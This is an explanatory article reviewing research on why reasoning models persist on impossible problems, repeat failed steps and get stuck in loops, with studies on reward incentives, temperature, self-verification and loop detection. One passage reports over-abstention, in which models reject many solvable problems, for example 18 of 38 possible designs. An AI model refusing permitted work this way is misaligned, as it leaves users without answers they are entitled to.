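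Most of these failures are quick wrong answers, not spirals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon may be an exception, since it returned no answer for 15 of 20 impossible beams, compared with 4 of 20 possible ones. Ten of those 15 runs hit a 45-minute time limit, but a time-out alone can't show whether the model was looping or doing a long calculation.

Continuing uses more computation for agents, which are models that act through software tools. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three strong models complete a set of tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and about 95% of a manually checked sample were truly impossible. They told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases and the small Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Runs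 that continued used two to five times as many tokens as runs that stopped, which is still far less extreme than Mythos Preview's 847 attempts with a tool that didn't work.

Switching on the reasoning mode reduced wrongful continuation in two mid-sized Qwen3.5 models, from 75.7% to 61.1% and from 72.4% to 57.8%, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest. The largest model tended to suggest outside services for the user to try, which the scoring counted as continuing. Having a separate model plan the task first helped much more, and the best pair of models wrongly continued only 2.6% of the time. A planner has to list the tools a task needs, so it is more likely to find that one is missing.

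Cheng and colleagues also report how many impossible tasks each model completed correctly, perhaps by recalling answers from public datasets. These counts are puzzling because they exactly match the numbers of wrongly continued runs (223 for GPT-5.5). Either nearly every continued run succeeded, which would mean the tasks are not as impossible as they seem, or the paper uses one count for two different things.

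### Why stopping may earn nothing

A common explanation for this behavior is how developers score reasoning models in training. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1, anything else earns 0, and a model has probability p of reaching the correct answer if it continues. Continuing then earns p on average and stopping earns 0, so stopping never does better, however small p is. If every training problem has a recorded correct answer, training also never includes a case in which stopping was right.

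The usual training method makes this more concrete. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training adjusts the probability of each attempt according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and every other attempt has −0.58. An attempt that stopped and said "I can't solve this" is among those at −0.58, exactly like a wrong answer. If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are equal and none of them is favoured. So under this scoring, training can make stopping less likely but never directly rewards it.

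There is fairly good evidence that rewards can change this behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues tested public checkpoints of Tülu 3, saved after each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained models on questions with missing premises. Abstention rose from 21.1% to 63.6% in a Qwen3 reasoning model and from 18.6% to 52.7% in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The trained Qwen3 model detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases, more often than it abstained, so it still sometimes detected a gap and answered anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues added a penalty for reasoning past the point where the model has determined whether anything is missing. This improved abstention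 by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter.

A prompt can also change the stakes. Yang and Wang told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9 and "cannot solve" would score 0. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for answering is p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, which is positive only when p is above 90%. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, without rejecting any possible ones. However, the prompt also draws attention to the option of declining, so the scoring may not explain all of the improvement.

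The claim that correct-answer rewards caused the problem is still an inference, since a new reward can fix a behaviour that something else produced. Kirichenko and colleagues offer the reward explanation as a hypothesis, and their results complicate it. In Tülu 3, abstention on questions with missing details had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, perhaps because the examples contained few such questions. The two reasoning models in their main comparison had learned from written traces, so rewards could have affected them only through those traces.

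That is possible, since the habit seems to spread easily. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small ordinary model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to unanswerable formulas. The model then wrote much longer replies to GSM8K questions, especially those with a missing number, and abstained less often. They suspect that reinforcement learning without enough pressure to be brief creates the habit and that distillation passes it on. Outsiders can't check any of this for the leading commercial models, whose training data and rewards are mostly secret. The argument also doesn't explain why a model that keeps going would repeat itself instead of trying something new.

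### When persistence pays

A model that gave up at the first difficulty would be much less useful. Extra thinking made s1.1 more accurate on answerable questions, and Hu and colleagues describe evidence that harder problems, with more possibilities to search, need training examples with more backtracking. Late attempts can matter a lot in principle. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But attempts in one chain of thought aren't independent, as the receipt showed, and Hu and colleagues also cite work in which reflection rarely changed the final answer.

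Repeated failure should gradually count as evidence that a problem has no solution. Suppose that 10% of problems are impossible, and that each attempt at a possible one succeeds 20% of the time. After ten failures, the probability that the problem is impossible is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.51

If the starting probability that a problem is impossible were zero, as it would be in a training set where every problem has an answer, no number of failures would raise it. Real models don't start quite at zero, since their traces contain doubts about whether a question can be answered. But the calculation shows why a few failures are weak evidence that a problem is impossible, and why a sensible stopping point depends on how common impossible problems are.

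Models don't always persist with problems that are solvable but too hard for them. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which models wrote more as puzzles became more complex, but wrote less beyond a certain difficulty, even though they had plenty of tokens left. So failing to find an answer doesn't by itself explain the long traces on questions with missing premises.

Models can also abstain too readily. In Yang and Wang's tests, GPT-6 Luna rejected 19 of 20 impossible beams, but it also rejected 18 of the 38 possible designs. The scoring prompt that helped Opus 4.8 led Claude Haiku 5.5 to reject 16 of 20 possible beams. To discourage this, the full training method of Gu and colleagues, which makes a model judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, deducts a point for abstaining on a question that has an answer and nothing for answering it wrongly.

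## Why does a model repeat a failed step instead of trying a new one?

How developers reward reasoning models may explain why a model keeps going, but not why it returns to a step that just failed. Pipis and colleagues offer the most detailed explanation of this repetition. They measured how often nine open reasoning models loop, then trained small models on an artificial task where they could isolate possible causes.

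### Which models loop, and when

The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American high-school maths contest, and there were 60 in all. Each model attempted every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. Pipis and colleagues' 30-token test for loops gave these results at a temperature of zero:

| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
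| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker-3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker-3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker-3) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

All nine models looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had some extra reinforcement learning, which made almost no difference.

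OpenThinker-3 learned from reasoning traces generated by QwQ-32B, a larger model. If it had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly, it would loop about as often. But it loops in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, so most of its looping must come from errors in what it learned.

Models usually loop more often on harder problems. OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models instead looped more often on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck announcing it, with lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached the answer more often on easy problems, so they had more chances to get stuck this way.

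These models all date from 2025 and most are small, so their rates say little about the leading commercial models of 2026.

### When repeating is the likeliest single step

In the first of the two traces that Pipis and colleagues study closely, OpenThinker-3 1.5B was working on the letter-pairing problem and kept restating how a word is formed. The task was to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. A useful next step would have been to notice that if the last word contains G, no word can consist of two letters that come after G.

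Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before its final loop and had the student and its teacher continue from there. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check whether each one contained a key insight into the problem. It found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in only one of the student's.

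So the student rarely finds the next step, while restating a fact is always easy. Pipis and colleagues show mathematically how this can produce a loop. Suppose the training examples contain n equally common kinds of situation. In situation i, the examples take the right next step, aᵢ, with probability 1 − p. Otherwise they take an easy step, a₀, which is the same in every situation, such as restating a fact or going back to the start. A model that can't tell the situations apart has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. Training minimises the average loss

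L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

where q₀ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the model gives to the easy step and to each of the n hard ones. Since these must add up to 1, the minimum satisfies p/q₀ = μ and (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) = μ for the same number μ. Adding up the probabilities gives μ = 1, so

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

The easy step keeps its full probability, while the hard steps divide the rest equally. Suppose p is 0.3, so the examples make progress 70% of the time. With two hard steps, each gets 0.35, so greedy decoding picks one of them over the repeat. With five, each gets only 0.14. The repeat, at 0.3, is then the most likely single step, so greedy decoding picks it every time.

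Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, although it doesn't require a motive. It also explains why a failed attempt may not help. After going back, the model has the same options, and it picks the same step again unless the failed attempt helps it tell the steps apart.

To test the idea, they trained a small model to find its way through a graph, a set of numbered points joined by links. A single link leads from the start to a junction, where five paths branch off, and one of these ends at the goal. The model gets a list of all the links, with the points numbered at random, and has to write out a route. Most of this is easy because every other point has only one way forward. At the junction, the model has to work out which path ends at the goal, and training largely failed to teach this. The training routes moved towards the goal 70% of the time and jumped back to the start the other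 30%.

With greedy decoding, the trained model went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, while choosing randomly at the junction would have succeeded 20% of the time. Shortening the paths made the right choice easier to learn, and the looping disappeared. The model was then almost always right.

Making the model smaller brought the loops back. In another test with short paths, a 12-layer model never looped under greedy decoding, but a 2-layer model returned from the junction to the start about 10 times per route and a 1-layer model about 53 times. The smaller models also overestimated the probability of jumping back at the junction, giving it an average of 47% with 2 layers and 75% with 1 layer, instead of 30%. So the formula can underestimate the problem, because it assumes the model learns the easy step's probability correctly.

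This mechanism works only if repetition and backtracking are fairly common in the training examples. That may be why the ordinary versions of some Qwen and Phi-4 models barely loop while their reasoning versions loop a lot. But some ordinary models, including Llama 3.1 8B, also loop.

### Making the same mistake again

The second trace is for the problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, and OpenThinker-3 1.5B correctly works out that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must each add up to 18. But it then leaves out the last digit and requires the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18. That would make the last digit zero, which isn't one of the eight digits. The model identifies the contradiction but repeats the same steps five more times.

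Unlike with the letter pairs, each attempt here makes progress, but towards the same mistake. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a different version of the graph task, where there was nothing hard to learn at the junction. Each training route followed a randomly chosen one of the five paths to its end, then returned to the start if it was the wrong one. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 20%.

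The trained model was typically off by only a few percentage points, but it tended to slightly prefer the same path each time it returned to the junction. Under greedy decoding, even a small preference decides which path the model takes, so it followed its most-used path about 12 times per route on average. It reached the goal in 44% of cases.

The model probably has some lasting preference for certain paths, and isn't just copying the earlier choice in its text. Its top-ranked path stayed the same between consecutive visits 80% of the time, and its second-ranked path did so 60% of the time. Greedy decoding doesn't choose the second-ranked path, so copying alone doesn't easily explain why that path stayed the same so often.

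The training routes in this experiment were as likely to return to a failed path as to take a new one, so the model had no examples of avoiding failed paths. Pipis and colleagues then changed the routes so that each path already tried was 10 percentage points less likely on later visits. After this training, the model never repeated a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. This suggests that developers could reduce loops by training on traces in which the model tries something new when it returns to an earlier decision. Pipis and colleagues haven't yet shown that this works for real reasoning models.

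A failed path can even become more likely to be chosen than any untried one. In another version of the task, there are ten paths. The training routes take the right path 50% of the time, four of the nine wrong paths 12.5% of the time each, and the other five never. Suppose the model can't tell the ten paths apart, and its first attempt follows a wrong one. It can now distinguish that path as one it has already used, and the training routes take such a path 12.5% of the time. The model can't tell which of the other nine is right, so they share the remaining 87.5% equally, at about 9.7% each. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the path that just failed. The trained model behaved much like this, following its most-used path about 17 times per route.

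The divisibility trace may involve both kinds of error. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, all 50 of its continuations at a temperature of 0.7 corrected the mistake, compared with 19 of the student's 50. So the student had difficulty producing the right correction, in addition to slightly preferring the wrong option.

### What higher temperatures can fix

Raising the temperature gives less likely steps a better chance. In terms of probabilities, the software raises each one to the power 1/t and rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, that means squaring them. In the example with five hard steps, the repeat scores 0.3² = 0.09 and the hard steps together score 5 × 0.14² = 0.098, so the model repeats itself 0.09/0.188, or about 48%, of the time. The table treats each step as a single token and compares this model with one that has learned the right step perfectly:

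| Temperature | Repeats | Takes the right step | Perfect learner takes the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 60% |

A higher temperature makes repeats less common, but mostly by spreading the choices over steps the model still can't tell apart. With six options, this spreading can never give the right one more than a sixth of the probability. At a temperature of 1, the model would need about seven tries on average to find the right step, compared with between one and two for the perfect learner.

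The graph experiments gave similar results. In the first version, higher temperatures mostly stopped the bouncing, but accuracy only reached about 20%, the same as guessing. None of the training routes in that version included a second path, so the model had learned to return to whichever path it took first. When Pipis and colleagues added some exploration to the routes, the model reached the goal 72% of the time at a temperature of 1. It still needed about 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

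In the version with nothing hard to learn at the junction, raising the temperature fixed the problem almost completely. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and the routes were about as long as a perfect learner's. The model's errors are small in this version, so added randomness is enough to make it try another path.

The small OpenThinker-3 models seem to have larger errors. They largely stop looping at high temperatures, but their answers are still longer than their teacher's. So the usual advice to run reasoning models at a fairly high temperature is sensible, but doing so doesn't make a small model reason as efficiently as a large one.

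It's hard to say how much looping in real models comes from these two mechanisms. The graph task has a known list of possible steps, and the experimenters can read off the probability of each one. In ordinary text, the same step can be worded in many ways, and several different steps may be useful. The detailed evidence from real reasoning is two traces, judged by GPT-5, from a single 1.5B model. Pipis and colleagues also expect other causes to contribute, such as a model's growing confidence in text it has already repeated. They had to retrain the graph models after someone found an error in the training code, but the new results still supported both mechanisms.

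### Failed attempts pull new ones towards them

The divisibility trace also suggests that earlier text can contribute to looping. OpenThinker-3 1.5B escaped its first loop only by making a new mistake. It then tried to list sets of three digits adding up to 17, and got stuck repeating "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no". When the teacher took over at this point, all five of its greedy continuations looped too. The teacher had easily corrected the first contradiction, so the confused text in between may have caused it to loop here.

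Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested this effect on a larger scale. They gave 11 reasoning models a set of problems, each with a wrong solution attached, and told the models to check that solution before writing their own. These are some of the results on 21 problems from the HMMT 2025 maths contest:

| Model | Accuracy with no earlier attempt | Accuracy with one wrong attempt |
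|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% |

The smaller open models generally had the largest drops in performance, and the strongest commercial models had little or no drop. The wrong solutions came from the best open models on each task, so they were fairly convincing and probably more misleading than obvious mistakes would be.

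In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each answer can be written as a tree of operations, and two answers can be compared by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Answers that the models wrote after seeing a wrong attempt were closer to it in structure than answers they wrote from scratch, though the models weren't simply copying it.

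Accuracy still dropped on most tasks when the models were told that the attached solution was wrong. When the models judged it wrong themselves, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did from scratch, but two Nemotron models mostly recovered and sometimes did better. A model can therefore correctly reject an attempt and still follow much of its reasoning.

Small programming models show a similar effect. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), models that could see their own failed program often wrote nearly the same program again. Asking them to explain the failure first reduced these near-copies by about a third. But a 1.5B model still scored 6.1 percentage points lower when it explained its failures than when it made fresh attempts without seeing the old ones. A 7B model did equally well both ways, but wrote 2.5 times as much when it had to explain the failure.

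Developers can train a model to make better use of a rejection. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of checking an attempt and, if it was wrong, solving the problem from scratch. When a wrong attempt was included with the problem, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 17.5% to 40.6%. The original model scored 51.9% when no attempt was included. The gains on three other contests were smaller, and the model became worse at using correct attempts.

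### Finding the step that went wrong

Retrying can still be a good strategy if each failure rules out enough other attempts. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, worked out when it should be. They treat an attempt as a path of up to n steps, with up to W options at each step. After a failure, the model marks one step as wrong, and this lowers the step's score for later attempts:

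new score = original score − η × (times marked wrong)

Here η is a fixed number that determines how strongly the model responds. If η is 1, three marks make a step about 20 times less likely relative to its alternatives, because e³ ≈ 20.

Which step the model marks as wrong matters most, because marking the earliest wrong step counts against every attempt that starts the same way. If the model can do this reliably enough, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to n × W. It can need far more if each attempt is independent. With 20 steps and a 70% chance of getting each one right, only about one independent attempt in 1,250 would succeed.

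If the model marks only steps in the second half of the path, it learns almost nothing from its failures about how to start. For a problem with n steps, its chance of taking a correct first step stays the same for at least the first 2^(n/2) attempts, which is 1,024 when n is 20. The model has this problem in the receipt example, where it rejects the total of 101 every time but never rejects the first sum, 47 + 38 = 75, where it made the mistake. Approving steps can also do harm, because a model that approves a wrong step becomes more likely to take it again.

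The theory also assumes that a model never continues from a starting point it has already rejected. Real models often do. Wolf and colleagues looked at failed attempts on AIME 2025 by three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and measured how many repeatedly resumed from a rejected starting point. They used both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, which chooses at random among the likeliest tokens:

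| Model size | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| 7B | 52% | 38% |
| 14B | 44% | 28% |

The pattern matches the one Pipis and colleagues found, in which models loop less when they are larger or when there is more randomness. Wolf and colleagues think these loops cause many of the failures. That may be true, but the figures cover only failed attempts, so they can't show whether successful ones loop less. A model might also loop because it has no way to reach the answer.

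Some retries help a lot. Wolf and colleagues took successful traces from the 1.5B model, cut them at various points, and had the model finish each partial trace many times to estimate its chance of success from that point. Most self-corrections changed this chance only slightly and some reduced it, but a few raised it sharply.

### Why a model's own checks often add little

Even if a model looks for its mistake, it may miss the error because it checks with the same system that made it. If it gets 75 for 47 + 38 because of a flaw in how it adds, it may well get 75 again when it checks.

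Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how useful such checks are in 37 open models. Their measure, verifier gain, is

gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Gain is the accuracy of the answers a model approves minus the accuracy of all the answers it checks. If 60% of all the answers are correct and 75% of the approved ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points. If the model approves every answer, the gain is zero. On average, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of models from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers.

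Checking may still be useful for strong models, but many of them already do it while answering, which leaves a separate check with fewer mistakes to find. The Qwen3 models, for example, used phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% of their answers.

Checks within a chain of thought seldom change anything. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), about 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier reasoning. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that usually fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures make checking look worse than it is, because a check on a correct step should confirm it. The share of its mistakes that a model catches would be a more useful measure.

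Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured this for ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers reconstructed each agent's first complete solution, ran the official test on it, and compared the result with the agent's own check. The agents checked their work more than 99% of the time, but they detected only 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, or about 30% of all wrong solutions. A check that found a problem was right 93% of the time, but when a check found none, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

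But the work these agents did after their first solution raised their success rate by about 25 percentage points on average. This is probably because they can run a program and see what happens, which gives them new information. A model that only writes a chain of thought can't do this.

Outside help is most useful when it identifies what needs fixing. *RefineBench* (2025) found that models barely improved their answers when they had to work out what was wrong on their own. When given the full checklist for a good answer, Llama 3.1 70B scored 43.6 percentage points higher by the fifth attempt than it did when revising unaided, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.5 points higher. Such a checklist reveals a lot about the answer, so ordinary feedback would probably help less. But the models could make many of the corrections once they knew what to correct.

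More reflection can also make answers worse. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of a model's sampled answers were wrong, but often did harm when at least half were right. Suppressing words such as "wait" would therefore save effort in some cases and prevent a useful correction in others. To decide when to reflect, a model would need some indication of whether its current answer is likely to be right.

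## Why is a loop hard to leave once it has begun?

A model may repeat itself once or twice because the next step is hard or because it is slightly biased toward the wrong one. The repeated text then becomes part of the model's input and makes further repetition more likely, so the loop can become very hard to leave.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect in a model with 750 million parameters. They copied a sentence up to 100 times in a row, fed the result to the model, and recorded the probability it gave to each word in each copy. They used sentences from Wikipedia and books, and strings of random words. After a single copy, more than 90% of the words were more likely than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off.

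Xu and colleagues suspect that the model repeats sentences because copying earlier text is an easy way to predict the next word. If "I love oranges" has already appeared, for example, the model can predict "oranges" after the next "I love". This usually works well, since names and set phrases recur in long texts. The model can't have learned to repeat whole sentences from people who do so, because consecutive repeats make up only about 0.02% of its training text.

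Sentences with a higher initial probability gained probability faster when repeated and reached a higher ceiling. Greedy decoding picks the most likely next word at each step, so it tends to produce the sentences that most easily turn into loops.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the effect in every model it tested, including one with 30 billion parameters, and even a single repeated token was enough to trigger it. The effect also occurs in speech. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into what two speech models had said. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

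### How the chance of leaving shrinks

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of leaving a loop on every pass. The chance that the loop survives 20 passes is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01

so almost every loop ends by itself. Now suppose the chance of leaving starts at 20% but halves after each pass, to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. The chance that the loop never ends is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65

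In this case, nearly all the loops that end do so within the first five passes, and after that the model almost never gets out.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured the real chance of leaving in 43 loops from two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. At low temperatures, it was close to

chance of leaving per pass ≈ exp(−Δ/t)

where t is the temperature and Δ is the gap in score between the token that continues the loop and its best rival, at the point where the gap is smallest. If Δ is 2, the formula gives roughly these values:

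| Temperature | Chance of leaving per pass | Chance of surviving 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 99% |

At a temperature of 1, increasing the gap by only about 0.7 halves the chance of leaving. In the real loops, the median chance of still looping after 320 tokens was 89% at a temperature of 0.31, about 50% near 0.5, and 6% or less at 0.75.

As the loop continues, though, the model's activations settle into a cycle and the gap stops growing, which fits the ceiling that Xu and colleagues found. The example with endless halving is therefore exaggerated, and at any temperature above zero, a real loop would eventually end if the model could generate tokens forever. But models have a token limit, and *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) points out that a near-zero chance of leaving then has the same effect as a lock.

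### Loops in long reasoning

Duan and colleagues built a benchmark called LoopBench to study loops in reasoning models. It has seven tasks with 100 problems each, all written by GPT-5. Three tasks involve long arithmetic (square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots), and four are puzzles (the Tower of Hanoi, truth-tellers and liars, route planning, and groups of logicians who deduce hidden numbers). The instructions tell the model to write out every step.

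They counted two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a string of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, one or more whole sentences repeat. These are some of the results, at a temperature of 0.6 for the open models and at default settings for the commercial ones:

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
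| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | Reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 24.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Ordinary | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | Commercial | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | Commercial | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Among the open models, statement loops are much more common in reasoning models than in others, but numerical loops are not. The two kinds also respond differently to temperature, so more randomness doesn't always help. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 1, statement loops in the distilled 7B model fell from 61% to 4%, while numerical loops in Phi-4-reasoning rose from 20% to 39%.

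The benchmark has some problems, including a printed example whose correct answer could itself count as a numerical loop. The task is to give the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places, but the root is exactly 9,999, so every decimal place is zero.

At least two of the printed puzzles are also impossible. In one, the model must find a route through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9), changing one coordinate by 1 at each move and avoiding points whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Every move changes the sum by 1, so any route must pass through a point with a sum of 3, which is forbidden. In the other, logicians can see the rest of their own row and know that every row adds up to 50, so they could find their own number by subtraction, yet in the puzzle they fail to do so for 35 rounds. Some of the statement loops may therefore occur because the model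 keeps reasoning about a problem that has no solution.

### What happens before and during a loop

Duan and colleagues traced how statement loops develop in two models. They averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence, then sorted the sentences into 200 groups with similar activations. The reasoning began to cycle through the same few groups before any text repeated exactly. They take this as evidence that the models repeat a meaning before they repeat its exact wording.

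This is plausible, but sentences with similar activations can differ in meaning. One group included "This seems like a complex problem" and "Wait, but that's not helpful", which have a similar tone but different content. The model may be returning to the same kind of remark without repeating the same argument.

Many of the remarks come from a model at an impasse, unable to find a solution but still generating text. "But", "Wait" and similar words become unusually frequent just before a statement loop. The model also gives these words more weight in its attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens. Duan and colleagues think the build-up of such words triggers the loop, but their comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal traces shows only that the two occur together. An impasse could cause both. Numerical loops seem to start differently, when a calculation fills the recent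 text with repeating digits.

Attention may help to maintain a loop once it has started. In both models, most of the attention weight goes to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, which makes a V shape on a graph. This pattern works well in normal text, but in a loop the recent tokens are all copies, so the model draws mostly on repeated text. The probability of the next token rises to nearly 1, and the activations for the same word become almost identical from one repetition to the next.

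New text can still break a loop. When Duan and colleagues inserted "Conclude now and provide the answer" into numerical loops, models finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 58% to 80% of cases. The distilled 7B model did so in 80% of its statement loops, and in 88% when the instruction came before the text began to repeat. These figures measure only whether the reasoning ended, so the answers may have been wrong.

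### Predicting a loop

An instruction that comes early requires some warning. Duan and colleagues get one from the probe that they had trained to tell looping text from normal text. At each sentence i, the probe turns the averaged activations into a score xᵢ, which is higher when they look more like those of a loop. A single high score means little, so they add up the evidence with a method called the cumulative sum test:

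Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal traces. A score above r raises the total and a score below r lowers it, but never below zero. The test raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

In an invented example, r is −2, the threshold is 5, and the alarm needs three sentences in a row:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
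|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

The slightly high score at sentence 2 has no lasting effect, because the low score after it brings the total back to zero. The scores stay high from sentence 4, the total passes 5 at sentence 6, and the alarm comes at sentence 8.

Across eight models, the test caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before they began, in most models about 40 to 50 sentences early. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal traces. That rate would be a serious problem in practice, although Duan and colleagues describe it as low. They tested on equal numbers of looping and normal traces. If only 5% of traces looped, and the test caught 75% of them with a 30% false alarm rate, only about one in nine alarms would be correct.

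The false alarm rate is also surprisingly high. The threshold was at least as high as the largest total in 50 normal traces, so a new trace of the same kind should exceed it only about 2% of the time. The traces used to set the threshold may have differed from those in the test.

### Editing the model to remove loops

Researchers at EdgeRunner AI tried to remove loops by changing a model's weights. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, they studied four of Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when asked for long factual lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" for all the rest.

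They recorded a looping run from each model and switched off parts of each layer to see which changed the probability of the repeated token. They then ranked the neurons in promising layers by their estimated effect on that token, and tried out edits on complete answers. The final edits were different for each model. To test them, they used new random seeds and six new prompts, four of which were rewordings of the originals:

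| Model | Edit | Loops before (of 96) | Loops after (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Reverse one neuron's effect and strengthen another's | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | Switch off 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | Switch off 3 of 3,840 expert modules | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | Switch off 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |

The 26B model sends each token through a few of its many expert modules, which are small networks within a layer. In total, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 runs.

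The edits did little harm to scores on general benchmarks. On the five benchmarks used while choosing the edits, scores changed by between −0.9 and +2.0 percentage points. On three others, they changed by between −3.4 and +4.0 points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the edited E2B model completed less of its lists, with coverage falling from 80% to 70%.

The evidence for the single neuron in the title is weaker. Reversing it removed all 13 loops on the prompts and seeds used to choose it. On new ones, it fixed five loops but caused three, reducing the total only from 6 to 4. The researchers also compared each final edit with five random edits of the same size. The chosen edits clearly did better in E4B and in some settings of E2B and 31B, but not in 26B. The neuron rankings changed a lot from one looping run to another, even on the same prompt. The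 researchers therefore don't claim to have found a general "loop circuit", and they warn that the edits may not work on other kinds of task.

Their most informative result comes from longer runs. They gave the two larger models 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, with 48 runs for each version:

| Outcome | 26B before | 26B after | 31B before | 31B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck in a repetition | 17 | 10 | 26 | 12 |
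| Still correcting itself at the limit | 17 | 29 | 6 | 26 |
| Finished | 14 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

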